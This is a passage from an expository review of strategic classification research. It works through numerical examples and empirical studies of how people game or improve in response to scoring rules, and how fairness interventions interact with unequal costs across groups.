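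Shrivastava and colleagues study pass marks in a model where a person's chance of being qualified depends on their features after they change them. With a single feature, they prove that the most accurate mark lies between the best mark for people who never respond and the best mark for people who only game. The decision-maker has less reason to raise the mark than under pure gaming because some of the people who reach it have become qualified.

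Suppose the score used by the college with two groups equals true quality, and applicants are qualified if they score at least 5 after any changes. A mark of 5 produces no errors in either group, because applicants are qualified exactly when they reach it. No single mark could achieve this when all changes were gaming. But a lower-cost applicant ends up qualified if they start at 3.78 or above, while a higher-cost applicant has to start at 4.18 or above. An applicant who starts at 4 therefore becomes qualified in the lower-cost group but not in the higher-cost group, and the college's decisions about both are correct.

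Shrivastava and colleagues' own model doesn't contain this gap, because each feature has the same cost per unit for everyone.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) assumes that gaming costs less than improvement. With a single test, nobody would then improve. Over a series of tests with promotion and demotion, improvement has an advantage because part of it lasts. Suppose a unit of skill costs 2 and a unit of gaming costs 1. People keep 80% of their skill until the next test, and they value savings at that test at 90% of present savings. A unit of skill gained now saves 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 at the next test, so its long-run cost is 0.56, compared with 1 for gaming.

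If the long-run cost of skill is higher than the cost of gaming, no series of tests can get people to improve. If it is lower, Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, well-spaced pass marks can lead people to arbitrarily high levels through honest effort alone. It helps if each promotion brings a boost to skill, such as more attention from a teacher. People still game when the pass marks are too low, because they can rely on the boost to make up for skill they never acquired, and they game or give up when the pass marks are too high.

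This model has no groups, and everyone faces the same costs. If skill cost a second group 4 instead of 2, its long-run cost would be 1.12. Members of that group would never improve under any series of tests, while the first group could go through the same tests honestly. A decision-maker might then conclude that the second group was less honest, even though the groups differed only in the cost of acquiring skill.

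A companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), makes the same assumptions about costs but lets chance affect test results. It compares people who never game with people who never improve. Tests that get harder in small steps can leave the people who never game better off in the long run, but under other rules completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

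### Changes that are only partly real

Some test preparation is hard to classify as either real improvement or gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds. Supporters of high-stakes tests want three of them, which are teachers working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. A fourth, cheating, is clearly bad. The other three, reallocation, alignment and coaching, can teach students something but raise their marks by more than their learning justifies.

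The formula w*·x can't distinguish study from coaching, because it gives the test mark the same weight however the student raised it. Suppose each unit of the test mark adds 1 to true quality if it comes from study but only 0.2 if it comes from coaching. In the running example, the lower-cost group raises its mark by 0.5 and the higher-cost group by 0.25. If the lower-cost group used only coaching and the higher-cost group only study, true quality would rise by 0.1 in the lower-cost group and 0.25 in the higher-cost group, even though the score gap would still be 0.417 in the lower-cost group's favour. To divide a score gap into gaming and improvement, a researcher has to know what people did as well as how their features changed.

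Suppose a borrower pays down a credit card the week before applying for a loan. The lender sees the same balance in each of three cases. If the borrower uses wages and keeps the balance low, they owe less and have become a safer borrower. If they use savings, their debt and savings fall by the same amount. If they borrow the money back after the lender approves the loan, the improvement lasts only a few weeks.

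Shrivastava and colleagues assume that people who change a feature to a new value have the same chance of a good outcome as people who had that value originally. Under this assumption, the borrower would be as likely to repay as people who always keep their balances low, which is reasonable only if the borrower starts to behave like them. Paying down a balance temporarily is also an option mainly for people with savings, since those without may be unable to make the payment.

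A response can even improve a person's score and leave them worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a concern raised by the writer Virginia Eubanks about tools that estimate the risk to children in a family. If such a tool treats past use of food stamps or public housing as a sign of risk, families may avoid this help to look safer, and their children may go without food. Although this is more harmful than buying books that nobody reads, both are gaming under the technical definition.

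## Whether people respond as the model says

The score gap formula assumes that people choose something close to their best response and that changing features is harder for some groups than for others. The simulations on credit and income data can't test either assumption, because they calculate the responses from the formula. A proper test needs real people's responses, and preferably a record of what they did before anyone rewarded them for changing.

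### Ten hours to prepare an application

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people can find a best response when they know all the inputs to the formula. In September 2024, they recruited 100 people online, with quotas for gender and education to match the American population. Each participant advised a family member on preparing a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the weight of every feature, and participants divided ten hours among the features, with the diminishing returns described earlier.

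Some participants saw two features, a résumé and a cover letter. Others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or clearly unequal.

| Features and weights | Best plan | Participants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | At most six hours on either | 21 of 27 |
| Four, similar | At most four hours on any | 14 of 25 |
| Two, unequal | Eight hours on the top feature, two on the other | 5 of 24 |
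| Four, unequal | Eight hours on the top feature, two on the middle features | 1 of 24 |

When the features had unequal weights, most people spread their time too evenly. On average, they spent 2.13 hours too few on the most important feature when there were two features and 4.11 hours too few when there were four. In the four-feature version, 18 of the 24 participants put time into the least important feature, although they would have earned more by spending that time on any other feature.

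These mistakes were common, but people may not have lost many points by making them. With two features of unequal weight, spending eight hours on the feature with the larger weight and two on the other is the best plan only if the larger weight is between two and five times the smaller. In that case, someone who split the time evenly would still get between 84% and 96% of the points that the best plan adds.

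A mistake that both groups share may also have little effect on the gap between them. Suppose everyone in the running example treats the rule (1, 0.5) as if it were (0.75, 0.75). The score gap becomes 0.438 instead of 0.417, and the utility gap becomes 0.180 instead of 0.208.

The same mistake can do much more harm under a pass mark. Take two lower-cost applicants who both have a true score of 5, with a mark of 6 and acceptance worth 1. Either could reach the mark at a cost of 0.667. The first has features (4, 2), believes their score is 4.5 and gives up, because making up 1.5 points seems to cost more than acceptance is worth. The second has features (2, 6), believes their score is already 6 and does nothing. The college rejects both. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a decision-maker can also lose from such errors, if the errors keep out a larger number of qualified applicants than unqualified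 ones.

Participants made another mistake that the formula rules out. The résumé started at 40 points out of 100 and the cover letter at 60. When the weights were similar, the people who missed the best plan put too much time into the résumé, apparently because it was weaker. In the formula, starting features have no effect on what people change. If people tend to work on their weakest feature, two groups with the same costs but different starting features will respond differently.

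The experiment shows how people divide their effort but not how much effort they would make, because the ten hours were fixed and imaginary. Participants earned $16 an hour for a survey that took about five and a half minutes, so they had much less reason to get the answer right than a real applicant would. Ebrahimi and colleagues collected demographic information but did not compare groups, so we don't know whether some groups make larger mistakes than others.

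### Paying people to change how they use their phones

The Kenyan phone experiment used real money and recorded what people did. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revision of their earlier paper, gives the fullest account. Their app imitated the ones that lenders in Kenya use to set credit limits from phone records. When the app rewarded a single behaviour, it paid, for example, 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

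The next table lists some of the estimated cost coefficients and the weekly change each one implies if the app pays one cent per unit of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Cost coefficient | Change for one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost none |

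These coefficients differ by a factor of nearly 100 million, while those in the running example differ by a factor of four. A rule that rewards texts would therefore produce a very different amount of gaming from one that rewards long calls.

The experiment also tested the shape of the cost function. In their 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues found that changes in behaviour were roughly proportional to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, although people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. The evidence for this difference is limited because few participants faced penalties.

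The data provide much less evidence about links between features. When the app rewarded one behaviour, 94.5% of the estimated effects on other behaviours were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers therefore set all off-diagonal entries of the cost matrix to zero. But some links do seem to exist. For example, paying people for missed incoming calls led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

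### When the app scored people with a full rule

In the last part of the experiment, the app paid people according to a complete linear rule. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant had a high income. Some people saw only this message, while others also saw the rule's weights and could use a calculator to work out what they would earn.

When people knew the weights, 75% of the estimated changes were in the direction the rule rewarded, though only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant. When people had to guess the weights, only 39% were in the rewarded direction. For example, the income rule rewarded making calls and penalized sending texts, but people who didn't know this made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts, though neither change was statistically significant. So people who know the weights tend to change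 their behaviour in the rewarded direction, but the evidence for any particular behaviour is weak.

The researchers compared a standard rule, built from the features that best predicted people's characteristics in ordinary weeks, with a cost-aware rule, which also allowed for how much people would change each feature once the app rewarded it. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The cost-aware rule deducted 0.11 cents and added a separate deduction for evening texts, which are harder to change.

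The table shows the typical difference, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics it predicted.

| | Standard rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted error when people know the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Measured error when people don't know the rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured error when people know the rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |

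When people knew the rule, the cost-aware rule had an error 11% lower than the standard rule. For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been due to chance. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If the decision-maker switched to the cost-aware rule when publishing, the error rose by only 9%.

This is a success for the method, but the formula overestimated the harm from publishing the standard rule. It predicted that the error would rise from 3.66 to 7.78, but the measured error was 4.64, so the increase was about a quarter of what was predicted. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes overestimates the error of rules that are easy to game, though it ranks rules well. One possible reason is that the app never paid more than 1,000 shillings a week, so large changes in behavior could go unrewarded. People may also simply have changed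 their behavior less than the formula predicts.

### How much people in Kenya differed

The researchers had data from ordinary weeks and assigned the rewards at random, so their experiment separates differences in how people respond from differences in their starting traits better than any other evidence here.

The revised estimates show slightly less inequality than the earlier ones. People who reported strong technical skills found it 9% easier to change their behaviour, and someone at the 90th percentile of ease found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. If one group finds every feature 9% harder to change, the score gap is about 8% of the other group's gain, compared with 56% in the running example.

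Technical skill explained more of the variation than any other characteristic the researchers tried. But the 9% is uncertain. When they repeated the estimate using only one randomly chosen paid week per person, the results varied so much that their average was in the opposite direction.

When the researchers removed the unexplained differences between individuals from their model, it predicted the performance of published rules no better than if it had assumed nobody would respond. So the Kenyan study is strong evidence that individuals differ in how easily they respond, but only weak evidence that recognizable groups do. The sample probably understates differences between groups, since everyone in it owned a smartphone and could travel to the same research centre in Nairobi. The main comparison was also by technical skill, not by income or ethnicity.

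To see whether a decision-maker could guess these costs instead of running an experiment, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers but including 13 experts, how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for money. The costs implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

### The missing jump at the pass mark

The Kenyan app's payments rose smoothly with the score. Under a pass mark, the model predicts something much stranger, and Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that this prediction is usually false.

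With a mark of 6 in the running example, everyone who starts between 5.18 and 6 moves to exactly 6. A chart of final scores would therefore show nobody in that range and a spike at 6.

Real scores rarely show this pattern. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly required 620 for their best loans. The scores run from 300 to 850 with no visible break at 620. The review site Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners whose ratings are just below a rounding point a reason to post fake reviews. The unrounded ratings show no significant jump at those points either.

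Letting costs differ between people doesn't remove the spike at the threshold, because costs affect only who moves, not where they stop. Assuming that people respond only approximately optimally doesn't help either. They may overshoot the threshold, but they should never stop short of it, because they would then bear the cost of changing their features and gain nothing.

I find the spike more informative than the empty stretch, because people who have never heard of the mark, or who find every change extremely difficult, will stay just below it and fill the stretch. The spike remains as long as anyone else stops exactly at 6. But a smooth chart of credit scores doesn't show that borrowers ignore incentives. Lenders use different cutoffs, and a borrower who can't calculate their own score can't stop exactly at 620. The chart is evidence against the combined assumptions of full knowledge, precise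 control and best responses, and any one of them could be wrong.

The Kenyan experiment shows that responses are noisy even when people know the rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite it as evidence that people overshoot and undershoot the boundary, but the experiment had no boundary, because payments rose smoothly with the score.

They propose that each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. This resembles the noisy signals of Avasarala and colleagues, except that the errors occur even when the decision-maker publishes the full rule. People then end up scattered around the cutoff, and the spike there disappears.

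The objection that the data are smooth applies only when the benefit depends on reaching a pass mark. When the benefit is the score itself, the model predicts no jump, so smooth data are not evidence against the formula A⁻¹w or the score gap derived from it.

### What a college gets wrong if it believes in perfect responses

A decision-maker that expects everyone to respond perfectly will set its mark too high. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of behaviour, this assumption leads to the strictest mark and therefore the heaviest social burden. In this class, people never spend more than acceptance is worth, and a lower mark never makes anyone's result worse.

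At the college whose applicants all have lower costs, a mark of 6.22 produces no errors if everyone responds. But suppose that starting scores are evenly spread and 60% of applicants never change anything, perhaps because they don't know they can. At 6.22, the college then turns away every qualified person in this 60% who started below the mark. With a mark of 5, it would make a third fewer errors, and qualified applicants would not have to spend anything.

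People who don't respond also undermine the earlier idea that a somewhat lower mark can be stable. At a mark of 6, the only applicants with scores between 5 and 6 are people who didn't respond, and all of them are qualified. A college that looked at its data would lower the mark to 5 to admit them. The other applicants, many of them unqualified, would then aim for 5, and the college would want to raise the mark again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no mark is stable in their model if any randomly chosen share of people, however small, never responds. A stable mark exists again when responses are noisy.

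### When officials control the score

Sharp jumps do occur when somebody can control a score exactly. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the example of high school exit exams in New York. Before grading reforms in 2012, the distribution of scores jumped at the cutoffs because teachers were raising some students' scores to just above them. After the reforms, the jumps disappeared, although students had as much reason to pass as before.

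A larger case comes from Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide who could receive social benefits. The score was a weighted average of a family's answers to questions about housing, utilities, education and family members, and ranged from 0 for the poorest to 100. Urban families with 47 points or fewer could get subsidized health insurance, so people wanted a low score. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied records covering about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. After 1997, when local officials learned how to calculate the score, a sharp jump in the number of families appeared at exactly 47.

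Camacho and Conover looked for towns where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% had scores below 47. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people had falsified the answers and not just the final score. The jump in recorded scores did not appear in household surveys that had no effect on benefits, so a real change in poverty can't explain it.

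Some families lied or hid their belongings, but Camacho and Conover focus on local politicians, who could win votes by making more people eligible. The jump was larger in towns with closer mayoral elections. It also seemed smaller in towns with more newspaper readers and community organizations, where cheating was riskier. A family's chance of a favourable score could therefore depend on whether its mayor was worried about losing.

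The jump at 47 separates families' response from their starting traits, because nothing about poverty itself would make families cluster there. The comparison between towns is less reliable, since towns with close elections may differ in other ways. It also compares places rather than richer and poorer families. Björkegren and colleagues cite figures that put the manipulation at the equivalent of 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

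They also cite a study in Indonesia that found a smaller response by households themselves. After a census included a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning them by 16% in a later survey. Saying no to an interviewer is about as easy for a poor family as for a rich one, so such misreporting needn't favour people with money.

### Sitting the test again

The best evidence on how responses differ by income and race comes from American college admissions. Students unhappy with their SAT score can retake the test, which takes time and usually costs money. *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* (Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, 2020) found that only half of test-takers do so, and that the share is lower among low-income and under-represented minority students.

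This difference alone doesn't show that retaking is harder for some students than for others. Those who retake may be more ambitious, or more disappointed with their first score. To measure the effect of retaking, Goodman and colleagues used the fact that students who score just below a multiple of 100 are more likely to try again than those who reach it. Students with 1190 points are almost as well prepared as those with 1200, so if the 1190 group later does better, the extra retakes are the likely cause.

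In their 2018 draft, Goodman and colleagues estimated that retaking the test once raised the scores used in admissions by 0.3 standard deviations on average. In the published paper, they find that retaking also increases enrolment at four-year colleges, particularly among low-income and minority students. Equal retake rates across groups could close up to 10% of the enrolment gap between income groups and up to 7% of the gap between racial groups.

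The jump between 1190 and 1200 is evidence against exact best responses, because under a linear score those ten points are worth no more than any other ten. Goodman and colleagues attribute the jump to left-digit bias, the tendency to judge a number by its first digits.

Low-income students seem to gain more in enrolment from retaking, yet they retake less. If all students faced the same cost and understood the benefits equally well, those who gained most should retake most often. Low-income students may therefore face higher costs, know less about the benefits or care less about enrolling. The data don't show which, and the estimated benefits apply most directly to students whose decision to retake depended on whether their score reached a round number.

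The study separates the effect of a retake from students' starting traits, but it doesn't show why groups retake at different rates. Its estimate that equal retaking would close at most 10% of the income gap in enrolment gives a rough sense of how much unequal responses might matter. Retaking is only one response, though, and tutoring or help with essays could add to the total.

Another response to credit scoring is piggybacking, in which someone with a long, clean credit history adds another person to their card account. The account may then count towards the added person's score. This takes almost no effort for someone whose parents have an old, well-managed card, but it isn't an option for someone whose relatives have no credit. It is nearly pure gaming, because the added person's own finances stay the same. In principle, a researcher could easily isolate its effect by calculating each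 person's score with and without the borrowed account and comparing the difference across groups.

### AI tools as a change in cost

An AI system that drafts cover letters makes one feature easier to change. This can widen or narrow the score gap, depending on who can use the system and how it changes their costs. Suppose the second feature in the running example is the quality of a cover letter, with a cost coefficient of 1 in the lower-cost group and 3 in the higher-cost group.

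| Effect of the tool on the cost of a better letter | Gain, lower-cost group | Gain, higher-cost group | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Halves it for the lower-cost group only | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Halves it for both groups | 1 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Reduces it to 0.5 for both groups | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Giving everyone the tool doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. If it halves the effort and expense of improving a letter for everyone, as a tool that polishes a good draft might, both groups gain twice as many points from the letter, and the group that was already gaining more gets the larger increase. The gap narrows if the tool replaces the skill or paid help that made letters easier for one group, as a free tool that writes the whole letter might.

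The hiring simulation by Pagan and colleagues resembles the case in the second row of the table, since candidates had unequal tools. Their CVs stayed the same, which separates the effect of the tool from that of their starting traits. But the researchers decided who used which model, so the simulation can't show how unequal access is, or whether applicants with better tools also write better prompts.

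Measuring the effect in real hiring is harder when an AI system also ranks the applicants, because its rankings can change for reasons unrelated to effort. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same résumés names typical of Black or white men or women, and in some tests added matching extracurricular activities. They had four models rank the résumés against job advertisements. When they changed only the name to one of another race or gender, résumés ranked in the top five fell out of the top five nearly half the time.

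Much of this was instability in the rankings. Replacing ten characters with adjacent ones on the keyboard, or line breaks with spaces, sometimes changed the rankings about as much as changing the name did. The models also favoured different groups. Among the top tenth of résumés, one model most often ranked white women highest and another white men.

People with identical records got different results in this experiment, even though nobody responded to the AI's rankings. A difference in AI rankings between two groups could therefore come from their records, their tools or their names. To measure how much the tools contribute, a researcher would have to rank versions of each applicant's materials prepared with and without the AI's help, under the same name, and repeat the ranking enough times to average out its instability.

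## What could narrow the gap

In the running example, a person who responds to the rule gains 0.75 points in the lower-cost group and 0.333 in the higher-cost group. A college that knows both gains and each applicant's group can subtract the matching gain from each applicant's score. This restores everyone's starting score, and with it the original order.

### Subtracting each group's gain

Subtracting a constant doesn't reduce the reward for an extra unit of change, so people respond as much as before. Members of the lower-cost group still incur a cost of 0.375 each and members of the higher-cost group 0.167, and their scores end up where they started. An applicant who changes nothing does worse, because the college subtracts points they never gained. Many applicants would be in this position if they behave like SAT-takers, only half of whom retake the test.

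The correction also reverses the utility gap. Two people with the same starting features now get the same score, but the one in the lower-cost group has incurred 0.208 more in costs. The college can't equalize both scores and benefits after costs, because equalizing scores means taking 0.417 points off the lower-cost group's scores, while equalizing benefits after costs means taking off 0.208.

The larger problem is that costs vary within groups. If a fifth of the lower-cost group has the high costs, diag(4, 3), and a fifth of the higher-cost group has the low costs, diag(2, 1), the average gains are 0.667 for the lower-cost group and 0.417 for the higher-cost group. The college subtracts these averages.

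| Group | Own costs | Gain | Correction | Change in score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-cost | Low | 0.75 | 0.667 | +0.083 |
| Lower-cost | High | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| Higher-cost | Low | 0.75 | 0.417 | +0.333 |
| Higher-cost | High | 0.333 | 0.417 | −0.083 |

The group averages now match, but two people with the same starting score and the same high costs, who would have tied without the correction, finish 0.25 points apart because they belong to different groups. People in the higher-cost group whose own costs are not high gain the most. A college could correct for each person's own costs instead, but it would have to measure them, and applicants would have a reason to make their costs look high.

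Using protected categories explicitly in decisions is also often illegal, as Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex and marital status. Neither Act lists low income, so an institution might be able to adjust for income instead. But income is easier to misreport than group membership, as Colombia found with its poverty score.

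### Changing the weights

A decision-maker that can't treat the groups differently can still choose which features to reward. In the running example, the score gap is 0.25w₁² + 0.667w₂², so weight on the second feature widens the gap more than the same weight on the first. If the rule keeps its length of 1.118 (the square root of 1² + 0.5²), the gap is smallest when all the weight is on the first feature, giving the rule (1.118, 0). The gap then falls from 0.417 to 0.3125. Some gap remains because the first feature still costs the higher-cost group twice as much to change.

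How much accuracy the college loses by dropping the second feature depends on how much that feature adds to the prediction of true quality. If it is unrelated to true quality, dropping it loses no accuracy. Suppose instead that true quality is the starting score under the original weights, that the two features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the groups are equally large. Final scores under the original rule then explain 97% of the variation in true quality, and the gap accounts for the other 3%. Under (1.118, 0), they explain 78%. The change removes a quarter of the gap but reduces accuracy by over five times as much as the whole gap did.

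Lowering the stakes works better here. If the college multiplies both weights by 0.866, the gap also falls to 0.3125, because it depends on the square of the weights. The two features keep their relative importance, so accuracy rises slightly. But applicants end up worse off. The higher-cost group's gain after costs falls from 0.167 to 0.125, compared with 0.156 under (1.118, 0). Lowering the stakes helps only when the benefit is the score itself, as when a lender makes its interest rate less sensitive to the score. If there is a pass mark instead, scaling down the weights and the mark together has no effect.

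### Equal acceptance rates

Most research on fairness in machine learning constrains the results of a rule and lets a computer find the weights. Common constraints require two groups to have the same acceptance rate overall, among qualified people (the true positive rate) or among unqualified people (the false positive rate). To satisfy the law, many of these methods use group membership to design the rule but not to apply it.

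Estornell and colleagues compared such a rule with an ordinary one that aims only for accuracy. They found that once people respond, the "fair" rule can end up less fair than the ordinary one by the same measure, even if everyone faces the same costs.

Suppose starting scores average 5 in an advantaged group and 4 in a disadvantaged group, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in acceptance rates is largest when the mark is 4.5, and close to zero when the mark is so low that nearly everyone passes or so high that hardly anyone does. A college that ignores how applicants respond to its mark sets it at 5 for accuracy, or at 5.5 if it also wants to narrow the difference in acceptance rates.

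| Difference in acceptance rates, in percentage points | Mark of 5 | Mark of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 34 | 24 |
| Everyone has a reach of 1.22 | 30 | 37 |
| The disadvantaged group's reach is only 0.82 | 46 | 52 |

With a reach of 1.22, a mark of 5 admits everyone who started above 3.78, and a mark of 5.5 admits everyone who started above 4.28. The second figure is much closer to 4.5, where the groups differ most. The stricter mark had narrowed the difference by excluding people just below it, who were mostly from the advantaged group, but these are the people who can most easily get back in.

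When rules use a single feature and the data satisfy some regularity conditions, Estornell and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs for some range of reaches if and only if the fair rule is stricter than the ordinary one. In the example, with equal costs, it occurs at any reach above 0.75. The stricter rule can also become more accurate than the ordinary one because it admits fewer unqualified people, so a college that tracks only its error rate would have no reason to suspect a problem.

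In tests with several features, the reversal was common in the data on law students and on crime in communities, and infrequent in the data on criminal reoffending. The responses were simulated, and some are hard to imagine because the community crime data describe whole communities, not individual applicants. The reversal also depends on the decision-maker failing to anticipate responses. If the college in the example raised both marks by 1.22, the stricter mark would again have the smaller difference.

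### When fairness changes the reward for cheating

*Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) allows a separate pass mark for each group and studies a different kind of gaming, in which an unqualified person can pay a qualified one to stand in for them, for example in an exam. The price doesn't depend on how much the score rises, and the result is uncertain because even a qualified stand-in may fail.

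The reward for cheating is the stand-in's chance of passing minus the cheat's own chance. If qualified people's scores average 6 and unqualified people's average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, this reward is highest when the pass mark is 5. At a pass mark of 6.5 the reward is 0.30, because the stand-in would probably fail too. If a fairness constraint lowers a group's pass mark from 6.5 to 5.5, the reward rises to 0.62. Lowering the pass mark from 4.5 to 3.5 cuts the reward from 0.62 to 0.30, because most unqualified people would then pass without help.

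A fairness constraint can therefore encourage or discourage cheating, depending on which side of the peak the mark starts on. Zhang and colleagues also find conditions under which a decision-maker that ignores manipulation does better with a fairness constraint than without one. Anticipating manipulation can increase unfairness if accepting everyone would benefit the decision-maker in one group but not in the other.

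People may also respond by improving. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that a fairness constraint can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve and strengthen the advantaged group's. The effect is more severe when the firm doesn't anticipate people's responses.

This need not happen in every population. Suppose the college cuts the higher-cost group's mark from 6 to 5.5. The 0.82-point band of people who find a change worthwhile then moves down by half a point. Some people who would have changed to reach the old mark now pass without changing, while some who were too far below it now find a change worthwhile. If the group's starting scores average 7, with a standard deviation of 1, the share of the group in the band falls from 12% to 6%. If they average 4, with the same standard deviation, it rises from 10% to 18%.

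### Limiting costs or errors

Two groups can have equal acceptance rates but unequal social burdens. Marks of 6.22 for the lower-cost group and 5.82 for the higher-cost group accept the same people from each group but, as shown earlier, put a heavier burden on the lower-cost group. If qualified applicants start evenly between 5 and 7, raising the higher-cost group's mark to 5.93 would equalize the burdens, but the college would then reject qualified higher-cost applicants who started between 5 and 5.12.

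Keswani and Celis, in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, look for the most accurate rule that directly keeps the gap in social burden below a chosen limit. With a single mark for both groups, a limit of 0.05 would lower the mark from 6.22 to 5.71. The burden would fall from 0.20 to 0.04 in the lower-cost group and from 0.46 to 0.09 in the higher-cost group, so qualified people in both groups would benefit. The college would be worse off, because it would accept unqualified applicants who started as low as 4.49 in the lower-cost group and 4.89 in the higher-cost group.

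Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, limit errors instead of costs. Their rule makes the highest group error rate as low as possible. A selective college that minimizes total errors will choose a mark of 6.22, as shown earlier, and all its errors will then fall on the higher-cost group. If starting scores are evenly spread, their rule sets the mark at 6.02, which gives each group a band of errors 0.20 points wide.

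One band contains wrongful acceptances and the other wrongful rejections, so the groups look equally treated even though every mistake favours the lower-cost group. Diana and colleagues suggest extending their approach to other types of error, such as false positives, which could address this.

When costs are not separable, one method for finding a rule starts by giving every group equal weight. It finds the rule with the fewest weighted errors, increases the weight of the groups in which that rule did badly, and repeats. The decision-maker then picks one of the resulting rules at random and publishes it before anyone responds. The guarantee applies to the average over draws, so the rule picked may do worse than the guarantee for some group.

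The method requires each group's costs as an input. A simpler alternative designs a rule for people who don't respond, then makes it stricter by the average reach. In simulations on four datasets, the alternative did nearly as well in all but one when all groups could change their features equally. It did much worse when small groups could change their features more than large ones. At the largest differences tested, its worst group error was about 2.2 times the method's in data on heart-failure patients, 1.4 times in German credit data and 1.2 times in data on reoffending. Heart patients have little reason to game their medical records, so these figures test the algorithm but are weak evidence of how much real applicants would gain from it.

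### Treating similar people alike

Group averages can hide sharp differences between people with similar scores. At the college with only lower-cost applicants and a mark of 6.22, a person who starts at 5.01 gets in at a cost of 0.98, while a person who starts at 4.99 gives up. *Individual fairness* requires that people with similar features receive similar treatment. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* proves that if differences in features produce large enough differences in the score, a fixed mark can't satisfy this requirement for either decisions or people's costs.

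The paper proposes drawing the mark at random, with a limit on how much probability can fall in any short range. Suppose the college draws a mark between 5.72 and 6.72, with every value equally likely, and announces it before applicants respond. The person at 4.99 now has a 49% chance of getting in and an expected cost of 0.32, while the person at 5.01 has a 51% chance and an expected cost of 0.33. The paper uses linear programming to find the most accurate lottery, but for individual fairness alone, that lottery simply puts as much probability as the limit allows on the most accurate marks until the total reaches 1.

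The lottery treats similar applicants similarly only before the draw. Once the college announces a mark, some applicants can again just reach it while others with nearly the same features can't. The lottery also does little about unequal costs. A higher-cost applicant who starts at 5 has a 9% chance of admission, compared with 50% for a lower-cost applicant with the same features. The paper's extension to groups equalizes acceptance rates by giving each group its own lottery, which brings back the legal problem.

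*Beyond Independent Manipulation* points out that individual fairness gives applicants a new way to get in. Because the decision-maker has to treat similar people alike, an applicant can become similar to someone it has already accepted. The paper models applicants as moving close to accepted people they can see, and trains its classifier on simulated data that include this imitation. It randomly varies which accepted people each applicant can see, because real applicants see only some of them.

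The paper's definition of fairness is strict: any two people within a set distance must get the same decision. If applicants' scores are 0.1 apart and the distance is also 0.1, accepting one person means accepting the next, and so on through the whole group. A yes-or-no rule could therefore satisfy the definition in full only by accepting everyone or no one. This is a good argument for lotteries, in which the probability of acceptance can change gradually. Imitation could also prolong a gap between groups, because if few members of the higher-cost group are accepted at first, later members who look to their own group will have fewer people to copy.

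### Telling people which fairness rule applies

A decision-maker that sets a separate mark for each group must also decide whether to tell people. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, suppose that the advantaged group has a higher mark than the disadvantaged group, and that people who don't know this aim for a mark in between. They propose publishing a list of fairness constraints that might be in use, without saying which one is. People apply repeatedly and work out from their results which constraint is in use.

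Lv and colleagues argue that hiding the separate marks raises costs for both groups. In their proof, a person first reaches the mark they expected and then has to move again to the real one. The proof assumes the triangle inequality, meaning that going between two points by way of a third can't cost less than going directly. Ordinary distances satisfy this, but squared distances don't. Suppose a lower-cost applicant starts at 5.5, aims for 6 and then finds the mark is 6.22. The two steps cost 0.167 and 0.034, a total of 0.20, while going directly costs 0.35. Lv and colleagues use a squared cost elsewhere in the paper, so the proof doesn't cover their own model.

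Hiding the marks does hurt the disadvantaged group, for a simpler reason. A higher-cost applicant who starts at 5.5 and aims for 6, when the real mark is 5.82, incurs a cost of 0.375 instead of 0.15. Aiming too high adds cost whenever cost rises with distance, even without the triangle inequality. But the applicant still gets in, so the paper's proof that secrecy reduces the number of qualified people accepted is wrong to count such applicants as rejected.

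The case against full disclosure is weaker. Lv and colleagues base it on the reversal that Estornell and colleagues found, but people in that model respond the same way to a single cutoff whether or not they know it was chosen for fairness.

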